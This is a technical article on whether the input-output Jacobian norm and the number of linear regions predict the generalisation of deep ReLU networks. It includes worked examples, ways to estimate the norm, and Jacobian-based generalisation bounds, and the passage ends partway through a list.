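# Input-output Jacobian norm and the number of linear regions as predictors of the generalisation of deep networks

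## Generalisation, piecewise-linear networks and the Jacobian

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training sets these so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. In image classification, the input is a list of pixel values and the answer is one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". To be useful, the network must also do well on images it was not trained on, which is called generalisation. Researchers usually measure this by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, though some studies use test loss minus training loss. A network that correctly labels every training image and 86% of the test images has a gap of 14 percentage points.

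Researchers can measure the generalisation gap directly with held-out labelled images, but explaining it is harder. To explain it, they look for a complexity measure, a number computed from a trained network that should be lower when the gap is smaller. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) let such a measure use the training data but not a validation set. Two candidates are the norm of the input-output Jacobian, which measures how fast the output changes near a data point, and the number of linear regions, which measures how often that rate changes.

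Studies of such measures report two kinds of statistic. A correlation coefficient is +1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 when there is no linear trend. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Kendall's version is the average score over all pairs of networks, where a pair scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap.

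### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The oldest complexity measure is size. Classical statistical learning theory measures the complexity of a whole class of functions, such as all those that one architecture can compute with different weights. This complexity, called capacity, is the class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the central theorem in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*: training error is a reliable guide to test error for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as the capacity shrinks. For the networks defined below, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring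 Generalization in Deep Learning*, cite a VC-dimension bound that is tight up to logarithmic factors and grows as the number of parameters times the depth. The guarantee is therefore weaker for bigger networks, and it is uninformative when a network has far more parameters than training examples.

Large networks can generalise well even when theory gives no useful guarantee that they will. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained it with the true labels and with every training label replaced by a random one, in both cases without data augmentation or weight decay (two common devices against overfitting). The network reached 100% training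 accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78%, about the level of guessing, with random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels, although the number of parameters was the same.

This measure does not explain differences between architectures of similar size either. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 5% more parameters than that Inception model. It also fitted the true labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 52.39%.

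A network need not be especially large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception model had.

Size can be a poor guide to generalisation even when all the networks train on the same real data. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer of varying size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. To test whether this was only because larger networks could express the true rule better, they relabelled the data with the predictions of a small trained network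 (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10), so that any network of at least that size could express the rule exactly. The test error still fell as they added units beyond the number needed for zero training error, even when they made 5% of the labels random.

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) plots the generalisation gap against the parameter count for 2,160 networks, all of which classify the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. The network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network in the search that could fit the data. A few large networks did overfit, so larger networks do not always generalise better.

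The benefit of size also varies. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) joins the classical and modern behaviour in one "double descent" curve, in which test error falls as capacity grows, rises towards the point where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Mathematicians can derive this curve for linear regression and a few related models, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory is still missing. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compares two networks, one with about 5.9 times as many parameters as the other, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The larger network was more accurate in only one of four matched settings. Each setting had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about the general trend,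 but it shows that extra parameters do not automatically improve generalisation.

In the experiments of *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), language models stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter, quite consistently across sizes, so parameter count is a fair guide to how much a network could memorise. It does not show which function the network has learned, out of the many that fit the data.

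How deep the puzzle goes is in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. Take a polynomial of very high order and penalise its higher-order coefficients more heavily. It will fit a straight line to data on a line and will still fit pure noise when noise is all there is. Wilson also points to an old bound that ignores the size of the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

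true error ≤ training error + √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training examples and P(h) is a weight that one assigns to the function h before seeing the data. If short descriptions get high weight, a network that compresses into a small file gets a good bound however many parameters it has. By this route Lotfi and colleagues certified a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters.

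Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied by appeals to the simplicity of individual functions. The length of a description depends on the language used, and so does a parameter count. The curves sin(αx), for example, have only one parameter, α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that no theorem links the simplicity of a single model, in itself, to good generalisation. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for every choice of P, including choices that give trained networks almost no weight. It does not show that training tends to find functions that a sensible P favours. That depends on the networks and the data, and has to be established separately.

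Newer theory has made some progress in explaining why that might be so. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data, with no preference for simplicity. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, then a random fit of width W and depth D errs with a probability that shrinks roughly as wdWD/n. For a wide network, this is much better than a rate proportional to the parameter count, which grows as W²D. Each small solution has an enormous number of near-copies inside the large network, so bad fits make up only a small share of the weights that fit the data. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead bounds the generalisation gap by the effective dimension of the features that a network has learned. In its experiments, this dimension often fell as the networks grew.

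These findings shift attention from a network's architecture to the function it has learned. In their 2017 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues set out three requirements for a measure of that function, none of which the parameter count meets. The measure should be much lower after training on true labels than after training on random ones. It should fall as hidden units are added and the generalisation gap shrinks. Among networks with zero training error that differ only in how they were optimised, it should correlate with the gap.

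### Networks made of linear pieces

The standard unit in these networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs, possibly with a constant (the bias), to get z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs, one per class, are called logits, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax converts logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

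An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, the ReLU passes a unit's sum along unchanged if the unit is on and outputs zero if it is off, so the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. This chain is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so the network is piecewise linear. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map. This is one of several definitions, and Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent ones in common use.

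The input-output Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate, with one row per output and one column per coordinate. It can be taken before the softmax (the logit Jacobian) or after it (the probability Jacobian). The logit Jacobian is constant within a linear region. For a network with one hidden layer, it equals W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

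A norm summarises this matrix as one number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it reflects how far the output moves on average when the input shifts in a random direction. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, so it reflects how far the output moves when the input shifts in the most sensitive direction.

### A small network in full

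An example network has two inputs, three hidden units, two logits and no biases. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the hidden units receive x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The rows of W₂ are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the first logit adds the outputs of units 1 and 3, and the second equals the output of unit 2.

At the input (2, 1) the hidden sums are 2, 1 and 1, so all three units are on, and the logits are 2 + 1 = 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Since D is the identity here, the logit Jacobian J is W₂W₁, with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the first logit by 0.2 and does not change the second. The Frobenius norm of J is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 1) = √6, or about 2.449. The matrix JᵀJ has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 2) and eigenvalues 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, so the spectral norm of J is √(3 + √5), or about 2.288.

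At (1, 2) the third sum is −1, so the third unit is off. The logits are now 1 and 2, and the first no longer depends on x₂. The Jacobian is the identity matrix, with Frobenius norm 1.414 and spectral norm 1.

A unit switches where its sum is zero. For these three units that happens on the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, all of which pass through the origin and together cut the plane into six wedges. Three units could in principle show eight on-off patterns, but two of them are contradictory (x₁ cannot exceed x₂ while x₁ is negative and x₂ positive, for example). Each wedge has its own linear map:

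| Wedge | Units on | Logits | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ > 0 | 1, 2, 3 | (2x₁ − x₂, x₂) | 2.449 | 2.288 |
| x₂ > x₁ > 0 | 1, 2 | (x₁, x₂) | 1.414 | 1 |
| x₁ < 0 < x₂ | 2 | (0, x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ < x₂ < 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ < x₁ < 0 | 3 | (x₁ − x₂, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| x₂ < 0 < x₁ | 1, 3 | (2x₁ − x₂, 0) | 2.236 | 2.236 |

The maps agree where the wedges meet, so the output is continuous there and only its rate of change jumps. For example, on the straight line from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the third unit switches off at (1.5, 1.5), where the first two rows of the table both give the logits (1.5, 1.5).

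Novak and colleagues ask how much a function's output moves when the input shifts within its linear region, and how likely a shift is to carry the input into a different region. At (2, 1), the Jacobian gives the first quantity. The likelihood of crossing into another region depends partly on the distance to the nearest boundary, the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.707 away. The two quantities can vary separately. Multiplying W₂ by ten makes every nonzero norm in the table ten times larger but doesn't move the six wedges. A fourth hidden unit with tiny outgoing weights would add a boundary but hardly change the Jacobian.

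## What the Jacobian norm measures and how to compute it

The small network above has a different logit Jacobian in almost every wedge, so one number for the whole network needs a choice of inputs to average over. Novak and colleagues choose the test inputs. At each one they take the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian, and the Jacobian norm of the network is the mean of these values:

Jacobian norm = mean over test inputs x of √( Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ(x)² ),

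where Jᵢⱼ(x) is the derivative of the probability of class i with respect to input coordinate j. If the test set of the small network held only the points (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two values would be 0.42 and 0.39, and the Jacobian norm would be 0.41.

The calculation uses test inputs but not their labels. Jiang and colleagues don't allow this, because they restrict complexity measures to the training data. Measuring test accuracy directly requires the labels too, so the Jacobian norm suits cases where unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

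The value also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the first-layer weights are divided by 255 to compensate, the network computes the same function of the image but every entry of the Jacobian is 255 times smaller. Norms from studies that scale their images differently are therefore not comparable. Novak and colleagues normalise all inputs to zero mean and unit variance.

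### The average response to noise

The Frobenius norm has a simple meaning in terms of noise. Add to the input x a small random vector Δx whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance ε. To first order, the probability of class i changes by Σⱼ JᵢⱼΔxⱼ. Squaring this gives products ΔxⱼΔxₖ, whose expected value is ε when j = k and 0 otherwise, because the coordinates are independent. Only the squared entries of the Jacobian survive, and summing over classes gives

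expected squared change in the output ≈ ε Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ε‖J(x)‖².

For example, noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate has ε = 0.0001. At (2, 1) the root-mean-square change in the small network's probabilities is then 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.0042.

The noise has to be small because the softmax is curved, so its slope changes as the input moves, and because a large step can carry the input into another linear region, where the Jacobian is different. Pixel noise may also be the wrong disturbance to study, since one photograph of a truck does not differ from another by random specks. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) concede this about their own noise-based measure in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, and would ideally disturb the hidden variables of a model that generates the images.

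### From logits to probabilities

Write σ for the vector of class probabilities. When logit k rises, the probability of class k rises at the rate σₖ(1 − σₖ), and the probability of any other class i falls at the rate σᵢσₖ. These rates form the matrix diag σ − σσᵀ, where diag σ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

J_prob = (diag σ − σσᵀ) J_logit.

At (2, 1) the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and their product is 0.105. The softmax matrix therefore has rows (0.105, −0.105) and (−0.105, 0.105). Multiplying it by the logit Jacobian, with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), gives rows (0.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 0.21). The resulting matrix has a Frobenius norm of 0.42, compared with 2.449 for the logit Jacobian.

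A second form of the same equation shows what makes the norm large or small. Let gᵢ be the gradient of logit i, which is row i of the logit Jacobian, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients weighted by the class probabilities. Then

‖J_prob‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the last layer of a language model, and the algebra is the same for an image classifier. The norm is zero if all the logits have the same gradient, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax. It is close to zero if one class has nearly all the probability, because ḡ is then almost equal to that class's gradient and the other classes have tiny weights.

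For this reason the norm depends heavily on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the last layer of the small network by a positive constant leaves the larger logit larger at every input, so no prediction changes. The two norms at (2, 1) change a great deal:

| Last layer multiplied by | Probability of the predicted class | Logit norm | Probability norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.245 | 0.099 |
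| 1 | 0.88 | 2.45 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 12.2 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 24.5 | 0.00000008 |

The logit norm grows in proportion to the scale, but the probability norm rises at first and then falls by a factor of about five million between the second row and the last. Accuracy is the same in every row, so the generalisation gap measured in accuracy is too. Neither norm can predict that gap unless something else keeps the networks' scales comparable.

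Training does not keep the scale of the logits fixed. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits lowers this loss further, so longer training can move a network down the table. Forouzesh and colleagues limit the effect by stopping once the training loss has fallen below 10⁻⁵ ten times. Novak and colleagues train for a fixed number of steps, and their CIFAR-10 networks with perfect training accuracy ended with training losses many orders of magnitude apart, which implies that their logit scales differed.

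The two groups also disagree about which version works better. Novak and colleagues report in a footnote, without giving numbers, that the logit norm predicted test performance less well than the probability norm. Forouzesh and colleagues found the reverse for VGG and ResNet convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, where the correlation with test loss was 0.414 for the logit norm and 0.116 for the probability norm. They attribute the probability norm's weaker correlation to confident mistakes. When a network gives a wrong class nearly all the probability, the softmax matrix is almost zero, and so is the probability norm, which wrongly predicts that the network generalises well.

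The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they were predicting different things. Test loss depends on the logit scale. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes the loss on each confident mistake about ten times as large and the logit norm exactly ten times as large, so loss and norm rise together although the number of mistakes stays the same.

In an experiment by Forouzesh and colleagues on a subset of MNIST, their preferred measure, the variance of the change in the logits under input noise, rose with test loss but not with the share of misclassified images. Its correlation was 0.958 with test loss and −0.757 with misclassification, so networks that responded more to noise tended to make fewer mistakes. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant chosen to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. After scaling, the measure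 still correlated strongly with test loss (0.841) but hardly at all with misclassification (0.087).

Their measure also averages the changes over all the logits before taking the variance, even though the average logit has no effect on the softmax output. In the wedge of the small network that contains (2, 1), the average logit is x₁, so noise in x₂ would add nothing to the measure, although it changes the probabilities just as much as noise in x₁.

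Another way to handle scale is to divide it out. In *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) take one logit at a time and stack its gradients at all the validation inputs into a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the gradients extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They divide these values by the largest, because the softmax leaves different networks on different scales, and sum the top tenth of the ratios to get a score. A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so its matrix has only one nonzero singular value and its score is 1.

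This score measures how much the gradient varies from input to input, regardless of its length. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.99 for networks with one layer to 21.40 for networks with four, while validation accuracy rose from 53.94% to 56.34%. More variation therefore went with better accuracy, the opposite of what one expects from a complexity measure.

### The norm and the loss at a single input

The factorisation also ties the norm to the cross-entropy loss at each input. Let y be the true class, p its probability and l = −log p the loss, so that p = e^(−l). The row of the probability Jacobian for the true class is

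J_y = p [ (1 − p) g_y − Σ σₖgₖ ], with the sum over the other classes k.

Its squared length contains the squared length of every logit gradient, and also cross terms, which involve the dot product of two different gradients. Novak and colleagues drop the cross terms without stating it as an assumption. They do state the next one, that the gradient of every logit has roughly the same squared length at every input. Call this M, the average over logits and test inputs. What remains is

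‖J_y‖² ≈ M p² [ (1 − p)² + Σ σₖ² ].

The other probabilities add up to 1 − p. The sum of their squares is smallest, at (1 − p)²/(n − 1), when the n − 1 other classes share this equally, and largest, at (1 − p)², when one class has all of it. Therefore

‖J_y‖ ≈ c √M e^(−l) (1 − e^(−l)),

where c lies between √(n/(n − 1)) and √2, or between 1.05 and 1.41 for ten classes. The expression is zero when the loss is zero. It peaks when the true class has probability one half, at a loss of 0.69, and then falls back towards zero as the loss grows.

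Novak and colleagues justify the assumption that the logit gradients have equal lengths by appealing to a theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks with fully Bayesian training, in which the entries of the logit Jacobian behave like independent Gaussian draws. Independence would also make the gradients of different logits nearly perpendicular and so remove the cross terms. Ordinary trained networks need not be close to that limit. At (2, 1) in the small network, the two gradients have squared lengths 5 and 1 and a dot product of −1. If the first class is the true one, the exact length of the true-class row is 0.297, and without the cross terms it would be 0.257. The error is worse when the gradients align. If they were all identical, the exact norm would be zero but the approximation would not. Novak and colleagues compared the formula with one trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 test images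 and found that the norm of the true-class row was tightly related to the loss.

The full norm adds up all the rows. Under the same assumptions,

‖J‖² ≈ M Σᵢ σᵢ² (1 − 2σᵢ + Σₖ σₖ²).

For ten classes this gives the following values:

| Class probabilities | Loss | Norm, in units of √M |
|---|---|---|
| True class 0.99, the rest spread evenly | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| True class 0.5, one other class 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
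| All ten classes 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| True class near 0, the other nine equal | very large | 0.31 |
| True class 0.01, one wrong class 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.020 |

The norm is large when the network's prediction is uncertain and small when it is confident, whether or not the prediction is correct. Swapping the true and wrong classes in the last row would cut the loss from 4.61 to 0.01 but leave the norm at 0.020.

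These values suggest why the average over a test set might track the generalisation gap. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 86% of the test images and is wrong and unsure, as in the fourth row, on the other 14%. The errors then contribute about four fifths of the mean norm. For networks with perfect training accuracy, the gap is the share of test images they get wrong. The Jacobian norm would then mainly estimate, without labels, how often the network is unsure, and it would fail to predict the gap for networks that are confidently wrong.

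The choice of test inputs over training inputs matters for the same reason. A network with a very small training loss assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1 on the training images, so its probability norm on them is tiny whatever its test accuracy. The logit norm does not shrink like this. Forouzesh and colleagues computed their logit-based measure on the training and test sets for a few architectures and found practically the same value on both.

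Novak and colleagues also compared the norm with the loss on individual test images. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, randomly picked five per dataset that fitted the training set almost perfectly, and plotted the norm against the loss for 1,000 test images. The plots have the shape that the formula predicts. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern.

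The length of the loss gradient with respect to the input does not shrink to zero on confident errors. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) shows that this gradient is J_logitᵀ(σ − e_y), where e_y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Comparing this with the expression for J_y shows that the gradient's length is exactly ‖J_y‖/p. Under the assumptions above, it is roughly √M(1 − e^(−l)), up to the same factor c, so it rises with the loss and then levels off. Computing it requires the true label, so it can serve as a penalty during training but cannot be used to flag mistakes on unlabelled images.

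### Whether the norm adds anything to the network's confidence

Novak and colleagues suggest using the norm to estimate confidence, but the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class is already a measure of confidence. If the assumptions behind the formula held exactly, the norm would be √M times a function of the class probabilities, so it would add no information to them. Any extra information must come from variation across inputs in the lengths of the logit gradients and the angles between them, which the assumptions leave out. Novak and colleagues plot the norm against the loss but do not test it against confidence.

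Liu and colleagues come closer to such a test in language models. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its last layer takes a vector called the hidden state and computes the logits, which are then converted into these probabilities. They take the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the hidden state and define the stability of a prediction as a fixed tolerance divided by the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. They compare stability with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σσᵢ², where σᵢ is the probability of token i. This is roughly the number of tokens the probability is spread over.

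Across 309 varied prompts, stability had a correlation of 0.95 with effective vocabulary size, so the norm mostly reflected how spread out the probabilities were. Among 360 cases chosen for high confidence, that correlation fell to 0.08, and stability had a correlation of 0.62 with the gap between the top two logits. In these cases the norm provides information that effective vocabulary size misses, though part of it can be obtained from the logits without computing a Jacobian.

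The 0.95 correlation means that predictions are more stable when the distribution is flatter, which may be surprising. The reason is the number of classes. When m tokens are equally likely, the approximation above gives a norm of about √M/√m. In units of √M, this is 0.3 for ten classes but 0.01 for ten thousand tokens. So a language model that spreads its probability over thousands of tokens has a small norm, even though an unsure image classifier has a large one.

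The correlations show how far the norm repeats the information in the probabilities and logits, but not whether it helps to find mistakes. A direct test would compare images that a classifier labels with the same confidence and check whether it is wrong more often on those with higher norms. A Jacobian taken at the hidden state also leaves out every layer between that state and the input.

### Exact and randomised computation

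Neural network software can differentiate a single number with respect to every component of the input in one backward pass, a computation that runs from the output back to the input. Differentiating the probability of one class gives one row of the Jacobian. Computing the exact norm for one input therefore takes one backward pass per class, which means ten passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

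Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this cost with random projections. They wanted the norm as a penalty during training, where the exact calculation would have been repeated at every step. For C outputs, their method works as follows:

1. Draw C independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a random direction v of length 1.
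2. Take the dot product of v with the network's outputs, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the input, in one backward pass.
4. Square the length of the resulting gradient and multiply by C.

The gradient in step 3 is vJ, a random linear combination of the rows of the Jacobian. Because v is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected value of C‖vJ‖² is ‖J‖². (One of the paper's formulas omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.) Varga and colleagues had used the same idea two years earlier and proved that any random vector whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1 gives ‖J‖² on average, without the factor C.

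One projection gives a rough estimate of the squared norm at one input. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for C classes, the variance of the estimate divided by its squared mean is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be up to 122% of the true value. Averaging over projections and inputs reduces the error. With one projection for each of 10,000 test images, the standard error of the mean squared norm is at most about 1.2% if the norms are similar across images.

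This estimates the mean of the *squared* norm, but Novak and colleagues' measure is the mean of the norm. Taking the square root of each noisy estimate before averaging gives a result that is too low. In the small network at (2, 1), single-projection estimates of the squared norm range from 0 to 0.35 and average 0.176, which is correct, but their square roots average 0.378 instead of 0.42. For ten classes, it is safer to run ten backward passes or to report the root of the mean square.

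A single projection was enough when the Jacobian norm was used as a training penalty. On MNIST, networks trained with one or three projections had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as networks trained with the exact penalty. Training with the estimated penalty took about 1.3 times as long as training without a penalty. The largest slowdown that Hoffman and colleagues observed was about twofold, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

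### Finite differences

The noise derivation suggests a method that needs no backward pass, which is to perturb the input, run the network again and measure how far the output moves. Forouzesh and colleagues compute their measure this way. In their comparison, it took 0.085 seconds and the Jacobian norm took 1.165 seconds.

The accuracy of a finite difference depends on the size of the step. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) points out that for the logits of a ReLU network, a finite difference is exact as long as both points have the same activation pattern. In the small network, a step of 0.5 from (2, 1) straight towards the nearest boundary changes the logits by 2.236 per unit of distance, which is the true rate. A step of 1 in the same direction crosses the boundary and gives 1.848.

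Finite differences also reduce computation when the norm is used as a training penalty. The penalty already contains a gradient, so training normally requires differentiating twice. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) replaces the squared length of the loss gradient with a finite difference, which needs only two ordinary backward passes. On large networks, this was considerably more efficient than differentiating twice.

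### The spectral norm and other norms

The spectral norm, the response in the most sensitive direction, requires a different algorithm, called power iteration. It starts from a random input direction v. Each round computes u = Jv and rescales u to length 1, then computes Jᵀu and rescales the result to length 1 as the new v. With each round, v turns further towards the direction that J stretches most, and the length of Jv approaches the spectral norm from below. For the logit Jacobian at (2, 1), starting from v = (1, 0), the length of Jv is 2 at first, 2.2804 after one round and 2.2881 after two, compared with an exact spectral norm of 2.2882.

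The product Jᵀu takes one ordinary backward pass. The product Jv carries a vector from input to output. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) computes it in piecewise-linear networks by passing v forward through the layers without the biases, keeping the on-off pattern of the original input. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) computes it using only backward passes, for software that supports nothing else. Each round takes two passes per input, however many classes there are.

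Roth and colleagues extend power iteration to a family of norms that measure the input and output changes in other ways. One of these is the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of a matrix's longest row. For a Jacobian, this is the gradient length of the most sensitive output. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the extended method can fail to compute this norm even for a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. With probability about 0.295 over the random starting vector, it settles on the wrong row and returns 1 instead of 2.

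Their alternative uses the diagonal of JJᵀ, which holds the squared lengths of the rows of J. They draw a vector X of random signs, compute JJᵀX by multiplying X by Jᵀ and then the result by J, and multiply this entry by entry with X. The average over many draws gives the diagonal. They then pick the largest entry and compute that row exactly, so noise in the estimates doesn't affect the result as long as the longest row still has the largest estimate. In the small network at (2, 1), the squared row lengths are 5 and 1. A single draw gives either (4, 0) or (6, 2). The first entry is larger in both cases, so the method picks the first row, whose length is 2.236.

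The number of draws needed to guarantee the right answer grows as the inverse square of the gap between the two largest squared row lengths. In a second version of the algorithm, which treats the dominant part of JJᵀ exactly and samples only the rest, the number grows only as the inverse of the gap. With ten classes, computing all ten rows is simpler and exact, so these estimators are worth using only for networks with many outputs.

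## Generalisation bounds that use the Jacobian

If a network's Jacobian is small around a training image, the output changes slowly there and the network gives the same label to every image close by. It is therefore right about any nearby test image of the same class. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) use this idea to prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap. They first bound the gap using the input margin, the distance from a training input to the nearest decision boundary, and then show that a small Jacobian makes this margin large.

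### From similar inputs to a bound on the gap

These bounds start from Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), which calls a learning algorithm robust if its loss on a test example is close to its loss on similar training examples. Formally, the algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the space of all labelled inputs can be divided into K cells so that the trained network's loss on any training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other labelled input in the same cell.

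The test loss can then differ from the training loss for only two reasons. Losses vary within a cell, by at most ε, and the training set may contain too many or too few examples from some cells. If cell i has probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ of the n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Σᵢ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n| ≤ √( (2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / n ).

When the loss counts mistakes, this sum is also the most the imbalance can add to the gap, so the gap is at most ε plus the right-hand side.

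Sokolić and colleagues choose the cells to suit the classifier. When every training example has an input margin greater than γ, they cover the inputs with balls of radius γ/2 and make one cell for each combination of a ball and a true label. Two inputs in the same cell share a true label and are at most γ apart, so if one is a training input, the network gives both the same prediction. That prediction is correct for both, so ε is zero.

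What remains is the number of cells, which is the number of classes N times the number of balls. The smallest number of balls of radius ρ that cover a set is its covering number. If the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel values, the covering number is at most (C/ρ)ᵏ, where C grows with the size of the surface. Setting ρ = γ/2 gives

generalisation gap ≤ √( 2 log 2 · N · (2C/γ)ᵏ / n ) + √( 2 log(1/δ) / n ).

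The bound is attractive because it does not contain the network's depth, width or number of parameters, which are poor complexity measures.

### From the Jacobian to the input margin

The input margin of a deep network is hard to compute, so the second half of the argument bounds it from below. Walk in a straight line from a training input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. At the start, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least the output margin. At the end, it ties with one of them, so the difference between these two logits has fallen to zero. The output vector moves by at most the length of the walk times the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian along the way, and the difference between two logits changes at most √2 times as fast as the output vector. Therefore

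input margin ≥ score / (largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near the input), where score = output margin / √2.

"Near the input" means within a distance equal to the input margin itself.

Sokolić and colleagues print the score as the output margin multiplied by √2, but it should be divided by √2. Take the network f(x) = x in the plane, at the input (1, 0). The output margin is 1, the Jacobian is the identity with spectral norm 1, and the boundary x₁ = x₂ is 1/√2, or about 0.707, away. Dividing by √2 gives this distance, while multiplying gives 1.414, which is twice as large. The error is in the proof, which treats a vector with entries √2 and −√2 as having length 1 when its length is 2. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) and two recent surveys, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), have √2 in the denominator.

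A second misprint affects the conditions that Sokolić and colleagues derive for a network to have margin γ. The printed conditions require the spectral norm to be below γ times the score, but the theorem requires it to be below the score divided by γ. The misprint would allow a network that needs a larger margin to have a larger Jacobian, which is backwards. Neither error changes how the bound depends on the Jacobian.

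One can replace the largest spectral norm near the input by something larger and easier to handle, at the cost of a looser bound. Sokolić and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Take the largest spectral norm over the convex hull of the input space, which contains every possible input and every point on a line between two of them.
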